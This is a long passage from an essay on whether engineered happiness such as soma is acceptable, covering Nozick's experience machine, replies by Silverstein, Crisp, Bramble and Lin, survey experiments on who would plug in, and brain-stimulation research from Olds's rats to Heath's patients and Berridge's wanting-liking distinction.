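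Nozick applies the third reason to psychoactive drugs. Some people see them as "mere local experience machines", he says, while others see them as a way to reach a deeper reality. One person may therefore refuse a drug for the same reason that another takes it, and Nozick doesn't say who is right.

Nozick then imagines machines that would supply whatever the first one lacks. A transformation machine turns you into any sort of person you want to be, provided you remain yourself. He thinks nobody would use it to become brave and witty and then plug into the experience machine, so something must matter besides our experiences and our character. A result machine produces in the world any result that you would have produced. He is most disturbed by the machines' "living of our lives for us", and he suggests that we may want to live our own lives in contact with reality.

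Nozick was discussing what we may do to animals and didn't mention happiness policy. He concluded that until we know what matters to people besides their experiences, and know that it doesn't apply to animals, we cannot claim that only animals' feelings limit how we may treat them.

### From refusing the machine to judging the life

In the 1974 passage, Nozick moves quickly from what we would choose to what matters. He is more careful in *The Examined Life* (1989), where the choice is permanent and friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines. He calls the choice "a question of value" and asks whether a life on the machine would be the best possible life, or tie for best. It would be if all that mattered about a life were how it felt from the inside. He sets aside whether we could know that we are not already plugged in, whether the machine's world might count as real, and comparisons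 with terrible alternatives such as a life of torture.

Bramble puts the argument like this:

1. Plugging in would not be best for a person.
2. If hedonism is true, plugging in would be best for a person.
3. So hedonism is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and most of the dispute is about how anyone could know the first premise. People who cite the machine often support that premise by saying that most of us would refuse to plug in. But this is a claim about our preferences, and it takes a further premise to get from there to the claim that something other than happiness is good for us.

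Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, argues that Nozick's argument relies on an ambiguity in the word "matters". If I say it matters to me whether it rains today, I probably mean only that I have hopes that depend on the weather. If I say that philosophy is all that matters in life, I may mean that nothing else makes a life go well. Nozick shows that we care about things besides our feelings, but he needs to show that those things also make a life go well.

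Silverstein looks for a premise that would take us from our desire to stay out of the experience machine to the conclusion that happiness is not enough. Well-being might simply consist in getting what we want, but people often get what they most wanted and are no better off. Or whatever nearly everyone wants might have to be good for them, but nearly everyone wants wealth, and some people live well without it. Perhaps only the things we want for their own sake count. Silverstein answers this with a story in which tobacco companies add a chemical to cigarettes that makes almost everyone in the world crave smoking for its own sake. The smokers don't enjoy it, and they refuse a cure. It would be odd to conclude that smoking is the one thing that makes their lives go well.

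The story shows that our desires can mislead us, but a critic of hedonism doesn't need them to be infallible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes a deductive version of the argument as invalid and distinguishes it from an inference to the best explanation. The second version argues that so many people value reality for its own sake because reality is valuable, and that this is the best explanation. This is a respectable way to argue, but a better explanation would undermine it.

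Nozick denies that he is arguing from desire. He writes in 1989 that connection to reality is important "whether or not we desire it", and that this importance is why we desire it. Bramble therefore reads the question about plugging in as a way to help readers see that life in the tank would not be the best one. On this reading, the evidence is that judgement, which most readers share. The philosopher Fred Feldman objects that in the 1974 text Nozick writes only about what matters to us and never mentions well-being. Feldman is right about that text, but the 1989 one supports Bramble's reading.

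Nozick also gives an example that needs no machine. We would not wish our children a very satisfying life that depended on deceptions they never detected, in which critics praised their art but snickered behind their backs, their partner had secret affairs, and their own children detested them. Someone living that life takes pleasure in believing he is loved, and he wants the belief to be true.

Nozick makes a separate argument in the same chapter about the order in which happiness comes. Suppose one life has four periods with happiness levels of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and another has the same levels in reverse. Both add up to 20, but most people would prefer the life that improves, and Nozick thinks they would give up some happiness to have it. If so, a government that only added up happiness would miss something people care about. This isn't an objection to the tank, however, because a customer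 could order a life that steadily improved.

### Layard's reasons for staying out

Layard values the sense of control over one's life, and he grants that his principle would be in trouble if people needed actual control as well. He also grants that most of us would probably refuse the experience machine, but he calls the test flawed. He thinks we would refuse because we would not believe that it could deliver the same experience ("no machine ever could"), because someone might switch it off, or because we might want to make other people happy.

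The first two reasons depend on rejecting the example's assumptions. Like Layard, Silverstein wants to save hedonism, but he rejects such replies because anyone who can imagine the machine can also imagine that it works reliably. For anyone who finds that too hard, he suggests supposing that customers can try the machine before committing.

Concern for others is a more serious reason to refuse the machine, and a utilitarian should feel it strongly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who wanted to maximize everyone's happiness would usually do better to stay outside and persuade two other people to plug in than to plug in herself. She could refuse the machine and still believe that only happiness matters. Nozick's stipulation that others can plug in too is meant to remove this motive, but people may still take their families into account when they answer.

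Bramble avoids all three reasons more simply, by asking whether plugging in would be best for a person if the machine never failed, rather than whether anyone would choose it. He says most people still answer no. Layard has explained why people might refuse the machine, but not why they would judge the life inside it to be worse.

A hedonist could also attack the second premise. Bramble describes a theory of Feldman's on which taking pleasure in something true adds more to well-being than taking pleasure in something false. The pleasures of the tank would then count for less, and hedonism would not imply that a person should plug in. But Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, cites critics who doubt that this is still hedonism, and they seem to be right. If two pleasures feel the same but one is worth more because of a fact about the world, then feelings are not all that counts.

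### Why we might value reality even if hedonism were true

A better reply for hedonists is to accept that people judge the machine life to be worse, but explain this judgement in a way that gives us no reason to trust it. Roger Crisp is the best-known philosopher to have offered an evolutionary explanation. In *Hedonism Reconsidered*, Crisp (2006) urges philosophers to take hedonism more seriously, and Bramble quotes the evolutionary account from a book Crisp published the same year. On this account, early humans who valued honesty and genuineness were harder to deceive and so understood the world better. Those who valued accomplishment in itself would have made better hunters, and the group would have rewarded them with food and status. We may have inherited these attitudes because they helped our ancestors survive, whether or not reality and accomplishment are good for us in themselves.

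Silverstein tells a similar story about a single lifetime. We learn again and again that deception ends in suffering, so we come to want the truth, and eventually we want it for its own sake. In the same way, a student may take up philosophy because she enjoys it and carry on after the enjoyment has gone. He adds the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick's observation that people who aim only at their own happiness tend to miss it, so experience also weakens our desire for happiness as such. The machine is a rare case in which both lessons are wrong, because inside it deception causes no suffering and aiming at happiness works. On this account, our horror of the machine comes from applying a good habit to a case it doesn't fit.

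The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Silverstein's argument depends on psychological hedonism, the view that people are motivated only by pleasure, and that refusing the machine is a counterexample to this view. The objection misses his point, because he is explaining where our desires come from and insists that many of them now aim at things other than pleasure.

He does go too far when he adds that happiness is probably the only thing good for us because all our desires trace back to it. Lin argues by analogy that this doesn't follow. If we hold our values because they helped our ancestors reproduce, that doesn't make our belief in the value of reproduction more reliable than our other beliefs about value.

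Bramble also asks how a desire for reality in one's own life produces the judgement that reality is good for people in general, and which judgements about well-being would survive this kind of argument. Crisp's argument seems especially vulnerable to the second question, because the judgement that pleasure is good also has an evolutionary history, which Layard even cites in its defence. If an origin in natural selection discredits our attachment to reality, it is hard to see why it would not also discredit our attachment to pleasure. Silverstein has a similar problem, because he warns that our intuitions about fantastic cases are unreliable but relies on one when he asks us to judge a world of joyless smokers.

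Bramble also offers himself as a counterexample. He is a hedonist and doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake, yet he finds it highly intuitive that plugging in would not be best. One philosopher's report is weak evidence, but this one comes from someone with no motive to reject hedonism.

Silverstein also argues, perhaps most convincingly, that when we recoil from the tank we may be noticing the loss of something other than well-being. A life spent floating is ugly and leaves most human abilities unused, but it might still go very well for the person living it. The philosopher James Griffin replies that he prefers reality because it would make his life better for him. Silverstein doubts that Griffin, or anyone else, can cleanly separate judgements about how well a life goes for the person living it from judgements about its other kinds of value.

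He may be right, but the retreat creates a problem for anyone who wants to base policy on happiness. Layard claims that happiness is the only thing good in itself. If the tank takes away beauty or human excellence, and these are worth having, then his claim is false even if hedonism is the correct theory of well-being. Layard would need to add that a government should care only about well-being, and neither Silverstein nor Crisp tries to show that.

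### Two lives that feel the same

Lin thinks critics of hedonism have been using the wrong version of the example. In his version, as *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) describes it, A and B have exactly the same experiences, but B has them in an experience machine, and nobody cares about B or depends on him.

1. A is higher in well-being than B.
2. If hedonism is true, A is not higher in well-being than B.
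3. So hedonism is false.

Nobody in this version has to choose anything, so most of the earlier replies don't apply. It doesn't matter whether we trust the machine, because B's life has already felt exactly as good to B as A's has to A. B also abandons nobody. We can't explain the judgement as a preference for the life we already have, since neither life is ours. And because the first premise is about well-being, we don't have to infer what is good for us from what we want.

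The evolutionary and psychological explanations still apply, because they cover any judgement that favours reality. The worry about other kinds of value also remains. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that A's life seems better because A contributes to the world, which makes her life morally better but not better for her. We can reduce this worry by supposing that the high point of A's life is climbing a mountain alone, and that she never tells anyone. If her life still seems better for her than B's, her usefulness to others can't be the reason.

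*Freebie Problem* takes its title from an objection to Lin. *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems* (2018) explains that the problem arises when two cases are the same except that one contains an extra good. Someone who is 95 per cent sure that hedonism is true should still pick A's life over B's, because reality might be worth something and she gives up nothing to get it. We would learn very little about what she values from her choice. This is a serious problem for a survey that makes people choose one life or the other. It is less serious for Lin, who asks which life is better for the person living it, because a near-convinced hedonist can answer that they are probably equal.

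A bigger drawback is that Lin's comparison can show only that contact with reality adds some value to a life, not how much. Suppose, to simplify, that the value of a life is h + r, where h is happiness and r is whatever contact with reality adds. Say an ordinary life has 60 units of happiness and a machine life has 90. Nozick's first premise is then true only if r is greater than 30, whereas Lin's is true if r is greater than zero. Someone who put r at 5 would accept Lin's argument and give up hedonism, but would still do better to plug in.

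Bramble thinks the change also makes the argument less convincing. He finds it much easier to believe that two lives with identical experiences are equally good than that someone halfway through an ordinary life would do best to plug in. Lin concludes that the machine doesn't decisively rule out hedonism but gives us some reason to reject it. That seems about right, and it is enough to put the first step of the Brave New World objection in doubt, but it doesn't show that a government should turn down a large gain in happiness to avoid a small loss of contact with reality.

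### Choosing for other people

Nozick asks readers whether they would enter the experience machine themselves, but a government would be choosing for millions of people, some of whom would choose differently. One person's refusal to enter the machine gives no reason to keep others out, just as refusing a sleeping pill gives no reason to keep it from a neighbour.

A theory of well-being doesn't settle what the state may do. A blog post by the writer Julian Sanchez draws on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon to make the point that what it is rational for a person to pursue may differ from what a just society might pursue on that person's behalf. Officials could lack the right to connect people who refuse even if hedonism is true, or to stop people who want to connect even if it is false. Nozick could think a volunteer was making a terrible mistake and still hold that a minimal state has no right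 to prevent it.

Theories of well-being have different implications for how officials should treat volunteers. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, the tank is bad for most people but good for the few who really want it. Bramble uses these people as an objection to desire theories, because we tend to think that someone who would welcome the machine is missing something. It is reasonable to think this about a friend, but it would be a dangerous basis for a law, since officials could say the same about anyone whose way of life they disliked.

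Nozick deliberately excludes lives of torture and compares the machine with an ordinary life. That is sensible for isolating one question about value, but a health minister cannot leave out people who are suffering. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that someone with chronic pain or depression could reasonably want to plug in, and Layard's extra weight for misery would put these people first. Many readers who reject the machine for themselves might still want it available to people who are suffering in these ways.

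One distressing feature of the original machine is that each person is alone in a private illusion. Nozick also imagines everyone floating in one tank, each given a matching piece of the same illusion. He finds this less objectionable, but still objectionable, because people want to share a world and want that world to be real. If everyone were connected, nobody would leave a grieving family outside, but there would also be nobody outside to repair the machine, correct a mistake in its program or raise another generation. Nozick can tell readers to ignore these problems, but they would be most of what a government had to consider.

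An essay from the Rotman Institute of Philosophy describes a scenario in which governments could store people in experience machines densely and cheaply, and discusses whether the threat of ecological catastrophe might oblige us to give up our preference for reality. It might, if catastrophe were the only alternative, but people could enter the machines to escape it without thinking that they are the best place to live.

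### What soma leaves intact

Soma and the machine both raise felt happiness by acting on the brain, and neither has to improve the life that the person is happy with. But the machine works by giving its customers false beliefs, and an ideal soma deceives nobody about the facts. A woman who takes it before work knows that she has taken it. She knows who her friends are, and they really are her friends. (The huge doses that John's mother takes in the novel are closer to the tank.)

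Most of Nozick's reasons therefore don't apply to the woman. She actually does things, she has a character that others can observe, although the drug may change it, and she remains as open to any deeper reality as she was before. In 1989 Nozick also said that he had no objection to plugging in temporarily, and that the machine might give pleasures that are "quite acceptable in limited doses". He objects to a whole life with no connection to reality, and someone who takes half a gramme on a Saturday afternoon isn't living that way.

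Lin's comparison doesn't apply well to soma either. It works because A and B can have identical experiences while the facts about their lives differ. Soma leaves people aware of the facts, so if two women lead different lives, they will notice different things. A hedonist can then attribute any difference in how well their lives go to a difference in experience.

The remaining idea is that feelings can fit or fail to fit what they are about. Nozick says that we want our important emotions to be fitting and based on facts, and that we want "a life and a self that happiness is a fitting response to". Suppose a woman takes soma on the morning of her brother's funeral. She knows that he is dead, remembers him clearly, and feels cheerful all day. Many people would think that something had gone wrong, even though she has no false beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same distinction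 when it discusses an "experience pill". With the pill, people choose between pleasure and feelings that suit the situation, rather than between pleasure and reality as they do with the machine.

This gives critics of soma an objection, but it differs from the one that made the experience machine famous, and it doesn't always count against the drug. A man with work he likes and a loving family may wake every morning in despair. His despair fits his circumstances no better than the woman's cheerfulness fits the funeral, so a pill that lifted it would make his feelings fit his life better.

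## What do people choose when they are offered the machine or the pill?

Nozick expected readers to refuse the experience machine, and until about 2010 most philosophers assumed they would. Researchers have since presented versions of the thought experiment to students and online volunteers. The share who say they would enter the machine, or stay in it, ranges from 16 to 87 per cent depending on the scenario.

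### People who are already plugged in

Anyone who refuses Nozick's machine also keeps the life she already has, so it is hard to tell whether she refuses because she values reality or because of status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for things to stay the same. Someone with this bias might keep an overpriced phone contract for years only because it is the one he has.

In 2006, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test as a way to detect status quo bias. People who think a change in one direction would be bad are asked about a change in the opposite direction. If they reject that as well, they need to explain why things happen to be best as they are. If they can't, status quo bias is a likely explanation for their answers. For the machine, this means asking people who would not plug in whether they would unplug if they were already connected.

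Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, wrote a version of Nozick's thought experiment in which you are already in the machine. You wake with a steel device on your head, and a woman explains that the life you know is a program you chose some forty years ago. Her company interrupts the program every ten years to check that customers are satisfied, and you have already chosen to continue three times. If you continue again, you will forget the interruption and return to your friends, family and projects. A reader who would refuse Nozick's machine but go back to Greene's program seems to care about keeping the life she has, whether or not it is real.

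But Greene's story differs from Nozick's in more than the starting point. Nozick's customer has to take the machine on trust, while Greene's can rely on three earlier decisions of her own. If she left, she would also lose everyone she knows and enter a world she has learned little about except the date.

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tried a similar reversal on 72 American undergraduates and published the results in 2010. In the version that The Chronicle of Higher Education retold, a man in a black jacket and sunglasses comes to your door one Saturday morning. He apologizes that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. De Brigard divided the students into three groups of 24 and varied what they heard about their real lives:

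- Of those who heard nothing about life outside, 46 per cent stayed connected.
- Of those who heard that they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent stayed.
- Of those who heard that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50 per cent stayed.

When he told a further group that life outside was nothing like the life they had known, 59 per cent stayed.

In this experiment, 54 per cent of the group told nothing about life outside the machine chose reality, compared with 13 per cent (three students) of the prison group. Secondary accounts sometimes misreport these results. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that only 13 per cent chose reality once the story was reversed, and contrasts this with the large majority who choose reality in Nozick's version. But that figure comes from the prison group alone, and a person can prefer a pleasant illusion to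 prison without being biased towards the status quo.

The Monaco group provides better evidence for De Brigard's view. Life as a rich artist is real and presumably pleasant, so people who care about reality and people who care about pleasure both had a reason to leave. Half of them stayed anyway, which suggests that something else kept them there. The group had only 24 students, though, so the true share could easily be 30 or 70 per cent.

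Their reluctance need not be a bias. Basil Smith argued in 2011 that people reasonably want to keep things they value, such as their friends and their home. In his broader sample from two countries, 71 per cent chose to stay in the machine when leaving meant starting life afresh. Rowland (2017) adds in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that reversing the story does not remove status quo bias, because the machine becomes the status quo. The bias would then inflate the number who stay, just as it inflates the number who refuse to enter in Nozick's version.

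De Brigard still holds his view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), where he adds risk aversion to the explanation and points to online worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experiences. The comparison is loose because Second Life users know the world is virtual, meet other real people in it, and can log off.

### Choosing for a stranger

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) tried to remove the distortions one at a time. On a single day in August 2012, he gave seven versions of the story to students in four first-year university classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing. Each student read one version. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original, 66 chose reality, so 16 per cent would have plugged in. About a third of those who refused gave reasons that contradicted the story, such as that the machine might break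 down.

Weijers then changed the story in three steps. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, gives the approximate effect of each:

- Rewriting the story to reduce irrelevant factors raised acceptance by 16 percentage points.
- Asking what a stranger should do, and not what the student would do, added another 12.
- Giving the stranger a life already split between the machine and reality added another 12.

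In the last version, the stranger is called Boris. He has just learned that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. He now has to choose one or the other for good, and he will not remember choosing. The student has to ignore the effects on Boris's family and on society and say what would be best for Boris himself. Of the 77 students who read this version, 54.5 per cent said that he should choose the machine. (Rowland gives the number of students as 82, but 54.5 per cent of 82 is not a whole number of people, whereas 42 out of 77 fits.)

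An earlier run in 2011 supports the last step. When the stranger already had a divided life, 75 of 124 students favoured the machine, compared with 45 of 93 when he did not. The difference was again 12 percentage points, though it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Trained philosophers seem to be only slightly more consistent. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, tested whether experts are immune to such biases and found evidence that they are not. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality misread or embellished the story, compared with 39 per cent of the laypeople who chose it. One philosopher, for example, explained his choice by saying that his girlfriend would be sad.

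Weijers concludes that his last version gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experiences matter. That is a fair conclusion, but the version is also a poor test of hedonism because nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine and nearly all of his least enjoyable ones happened in reality. A student might think that reality is good for Boris but that the machine's much greater pleasure outweighs it.

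### When both lives are equally happy

Rowland therefore ran the Boris story again. The main change was that half of Boris's best experiences now happened in the machine and half in real life, and he would be equally happy whichever he chose. Of 81 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, 73 said that Boris should choose real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine was safer or more pleasant.

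Rowland did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is the answer a hedonist should give. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this severely undermines the study. That seems too harsh, because Rowland also asked people to explain their choice. Only one of the 73 said that it made no difference, and most said that reality matters in itself. People with no preference should also have split about evenly between the two boxes. The freebie problem remains, since Boris loses nothing by choosing the real life.

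Rowland's result and Weijers's are compatible. Suppose again that the machine offers 90 units of happiness and ordinary life 60. Someone who thinks contact with reality is worth another 20 will send Boris into the machine, since 90 is more than 80. If both offer equal happiness, the same person will send him to reality. *Experience machines, conflicting intuitions* similarly argues that people answer these stories by weighing trade-offs, not by judging which things have value. On this reading, most people think reality is worth something, and perhaps half of them would give it up for a large enough gain in pleasure.

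### Friends, pills and pure pleasure

People may value reality largely because other people are in it. In Weijers's 2018 experiments, 140 American workers on Mechanical Turk read a story set in 2062 in which they were offered a permanent place in a machine built for one person. They would meet enhanced versions of their favourite people there, but nobody real. Told to ignore the effects on their families, 42 per cent said that accepting would be best for them. A second group of 101 read the same story, except that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and would never be in contact again. In that group, 68 per cent accepted.

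Weijers infers that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable, because the share of people choosing reality fell from 58 to 32 per cent. But that share measures how many people preferred reality, not how much they valued it, and a small change in value could change the answer of someone close to the borderline. The added detail that everyone they trust has chosen the machine also gives people a reason to think well of it.

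People who had felt depressed more often in the past week were more likely to accept the solitary machine, as were people interested in virtual reality. Weijers warns that he tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these links may be due to chance. The link with depression would make sense, however, if people compare the machine with their actual lives.

Weijers initially treated refusing the machine as irrational, arguing in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that status quo bias best explained it. In *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), he asks whether wanting familiar people around is a bias at all. The later question is better, because a woman who won't leave her husband for a happier marriage is not necessarily making a mistake.

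In experiments published online in 2017, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29 per cent of people accepted Nozick's experience machine, while 53 per cent accepted an experience pill, which is closer to soma. Acceptance rose to 89 per cent for a pill that improves how a person functions but does not act directly on how life feels. Soma therefore looks much more acceptable than the machine, probably in part because it leaves people in contact with the world. Since so many people accepted the functioning pill, a general dislike of altering the brain probably does not explain most of the resistance to the experience pill.

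In *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, Kelly Inglis (2021) thinks the usual machine is too attractive to test hedonism. It offers a rich life with many opportunities, possibly including the pursuit of truth, beauty or philosophy, so someone might accept it for those things and not for the pleasure. She therefore described a future in which all of humanity is connected to a machine that provides pleasure and nothing else, with no simulated world. Only 5.3 per cent of respondents thought this would be a good future to achieve.

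Her machine resembles Smart's electrode more than Nozick's tank, and people's reaction to it suggests that few of them accept Bentham's view that only the amount of pleasure counts. But she changed two things at once, so respondents may have disliked an existence with no content, or the thought that nobody would be left outside. A story in which one volunteer connects to a pure pleasure machine while everyone else stays outside would help to separate these explanations.

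### Jobs, sleep and happiness

All these stories are far from ordinary life, and people may not be able to imagine them properly. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, the economists Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked a similar question about familiar choices. They surveyed 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 Cornell students. For each pair of options, they asked people which one they would choose and which would make them happier. One choice was between a job paying $80,000 that allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 that allowed six.

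On average, people chose the option they expected to make them happier 83 per cent of the time. Expected happiness was by far the best single predictor of choice. How often people chose the other option varied a lot with the decision, as these results from the Cornell students show. The results exclude students who expected no difference in happiness.

| Decision | Chose the option they did not expect to make them happier |
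|---|---|
| An apple or an orange | 5% |
| More sleep or more income | 24% |
| A selective college or a more sociable one | 25% |
| An interesting path or a practical career | 38% |

The researchers included the fruit question as a check because they expected little besides happiness to matter there. Mismatches between choice and expected happiness showed no clear direction in that question, but they did in the larger decisions. In the career question, 35 per cent chose the practical path although they expected the interesting one to make them happier, and only 3 per cent did the reverse. People also favoured money more when choosing than when predicting happiness. A sense of purpose, control over one's life, the happiness of one's family and social status helped to explain people's choices, beyond the happiness they expected for themselves.

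UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* describes this research as a challenge to the idea that such choices are mistakes. The students expected to be less happy, so they did not make a mistake in forecasting, though they might still have made one in judgement. Some psychologists think that people give too much weight to things they can count, such as salary, and too little to how they will feel. A defender of Layard could also say that a student who takes the practical career to please her parents is still seeking happiness, but for them rather than herself. The choices were also hypothetical, so some people may have described the choice they thought they ought to make.

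Later work suggests that here, too, people tend to prefer what they already have. Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021), in *Better the devil you know*, asked 4,000 people in Britain and the United States to choose between lives with different levels of happiness and physical health. Happier people were more likely to choose the happy lives, and healthier people the healthy ones. Both groups may be attached to their own situation, or they may know more about what they would be giving up.

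Culture also seems to matter. PsyPost's *Happiness maximization appears to be a culturally specific preference* reports on a large international survey suggesting that the wish for as much happiness as possible is not universal and is associated with Western societies. Most participants were university students describing themselves, and none chose whether to enter a machine. Still, De Brigard and Weijers drew their samples from the United States and New Zealand, so their results may overstate how attractive the machine would be elsewhere.

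### What a majority can decide

Together, the experiments make it very unlikely that most people want only happiness. Most choose reality when doing so requires no sacrifice, nearly everyone rejects pure pleasure for all, and many expect to take a practical career that they think will make them less happy. But the experiments do not support the idea that no amount of happiness would persuade people to give up contact with reality. Many would give it up, especially on someone else's behalf or if their friends had already entered the machine.

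The surveys can't show who is right about well-being. The 84 per cent who refuse the machine may be afraid of change, and the 55 per cent who send Boris into it may be underestimating what he would lose. But the surveys do weaken the argument that the value of reality best explains why so many people prefer it. That argument depends on a stable preference, and the share of people who prefer reality to a happier life in the machine differs by nearly 40 percentage points between Nozick's wording and Weijers's.

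People's preferences also matter because a democratic government needs their consent, even when they are mistaken about their own good. Hindriks and Douven's figures suggest that about half of people might take a happiness pill and half would not. That gives some support to letting people buy one, but none to giving it to everybody. Inglis came closest to asking about a policy for a whole society, and hardly anyone approved, but her machine is much more extreme than soma.

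A government could probably win more support for soma by choosing how to word the question, and it might also win more by asking after it had handed out the drug. Half of De Brigard's Monaco group preferred the life they knew to a real and luxurious one, so people already used to soma might vote to keep it even if most of them would once have voted against starting it.

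## Could a drug or an electrode produce lasting contentment?

About half of the participants in Hindriks and Douven's experiments said they would take a happiness pill, but the researchers had told them to suppose that it worked. The third step of the Brave New World objection makes a similar assumption, and adds that engineered contentment would produce more happiness than any other policy. The evidence on whether anything could do this begins with James Olds and Peter Milner's experiments on rats, which led J. J. C. Smart to imagine his electrode operator.

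### What the rats worked for

Olds went to McGill University in Montreal in 1953 and set out to study a part of the midbrain that helps control sleep. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999) quotes his account of what happened next. One electrode missed its target and landed in a different nerve pathway. Olds gave this rat's brain a mild shock whenever it went to one corner of a large box, and it kept going back. He could soon lead it to almost any spot by giving it a shock for each step in the right direction. He then withheld its food for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped maze with mash in both arms. The rat received a shock halfway down the right arm and always stopped there instead of going on to the food.

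Milner, a graduate student in the same laboratory, had taught Olds how to implant electrodes. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, announced the discovery. To measure its strength, Olds let rats stimulate their own brains by stepping on a pedal and counted how often they did so. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, gives rates that depend heavily on where the electrode was:

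| Electrode site | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Any site, current off | about 25 in the first hour, then 5 or fewer |
| Anterior forebrain | about 200 |
| Anterior hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Preoptic area | about 3,000 |
| Posterior hypothalamus | about 5,000 |
| Tegmentum, in the midbrain | up to 7,000 |

The rats also crossed a grid that shocked their feet to keep earning stimulation. Well-fed rats endured far stronger shocks for it than rats that had gone 24 hours without food endured for a meal. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats a short daily session in which they could press for food or for stimulation. Some with electrodes in the hypothalamus chose stimulation and starved.

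The effect often did not wear off, which is the most interesting result for anyone hoping to build soma. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept pressing at the same rate for an hour a day over several months. One with all-day access pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. But this was not true everywhere in the brain. A rat with an electrode in the septal area, near the front, pressed 1,000 times when it had an hour a day, and only 1,000 times in total when it had 24 hours.

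It is less clear that the rats enjoyed the stimulation. When Olds switched off the current, his first lever-pressing rat tried about seven more times and went to sleep, and one free shock was enough to start it pressing again. That suggests the current created some of the desire for more. It can't have created all of it, because rats that ran a maze for stimulation got faster from day to day even on their first run, before they had received any that day. Olds took his results to support the old hedonistic view that the pursuit of pleasure drives behaviour as well as the avoidance of pain, but he had measured only how strongly the current attracted the rats, not whether they enjoyed it.

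### Patients with a button

People can describe how electrical brain stimulation feels. In 1950 physicians at Tulane University in New Orleans, led by the psychiatrist Robert Heath, began a brain stimulation programme that lasted three decades and involved about 100 patients. They first studied schizophrenia and later other conditions. According to *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (2000), a study of the programme's ethics, the press and the profession praised the work for almost twenty years, and sharp public criticism began only in the early 1970s.

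In 1963 Heath described two patients who could stimulate themselves, in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*. He reported that patients will press a button at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. One of them had narcolepsy, which makes people fall asleep without warning, and carried a small stimulator that counted his presses over seventeen weeks. José Delgado, a physiologist who did similar research, retells the case in *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*. The man's favourite button, which stimulated the septal region, made him feel good, as if he were building up to an orgasm. He never reached it, and he often felt impatient and anxious. (The button did relieve his narcolepsy.)

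Heath's most notorious patient, known as B-19, was a 24-year-old gay man with epilepsy and a history of suicidal depression. In 1970, when American psychiatry still classed homosexuality as a disorder, Heath used septal stimulation to try to make him heterosexual. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* presents the experiment as an example of cultural prejudice in science. Moan and Heath (1972) wrote in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* that the stimulation produced pleasure, euphoria, relaxation and confidence. A patient can describe his feelings, as a rat cannot, but this account comes through researchers who wanted the treatment to work.

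A later case is better documented. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Her doctors had implanted it to treat chronic pain, but it also gave her erotic sensations. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the details. She ran the stimulator continuously at three-quarters of its maximum and added short bursts at full strength, though these never brought her to orgasm. At her worst she did this all day, despite episodes of racing heartbeat, and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic sore on the finger she used to adjust the dial. The case report adds that she sometimes begged her family to keep the device from her, then soon demanded it back.

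Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. The case should also disturb a follower of Bentham, because anyone who judged the woman's happiness by how often she chose the current would have thought her among the happiest people alive.

### Wanting and liking

Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has spent decades separating wanting, the pull that makes an animal pursue something, from liking, the pleasure the animal gets from having it. The two usually go together, but a smoker who craves a cigarette and then barely enjoys it wants it more than he likes it.

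Berridge measures liking in animals by filming their faces. Rats lick their lips when sugar touches their tongues and gape at something bitter, and human babies react in much the same way. In 1989 he and his colleagues used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in a part of the brain that many scientists then regarded as the pleasure system. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved if nobody had fed them, but they still licked their lips at sugar. Mice bred to have extra dopamine worked harder than ordinary mice for something sweet but did not appear to like it more.

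Berridge also tested electrodes with Elliot Valenstein. They stimulated the hypothalamus of rats at sites where the current made them eat, and filmed them while they tasted sugar. If the current had made food more delicious, the rats should have licked their lips more. They did not, and they sometimes looked as if they disliked the taste. The current made the rats want food without making them enjoy it more.

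Liking seems to depend on much smaller areas. In the rat's nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward circuitry, Berridge's group found a spot of about a cubic millimetre where an opioid drug makes rats lick their lips more when they taste sugar, a sign of pleasure. Just outside that spot, the same drug makes rats eat more without increasing their signs of pleasure. A clinical electrode excites every kind of cell around its tip, so it is poorly suited to such a small target and could easily cause far more wanting than liking.

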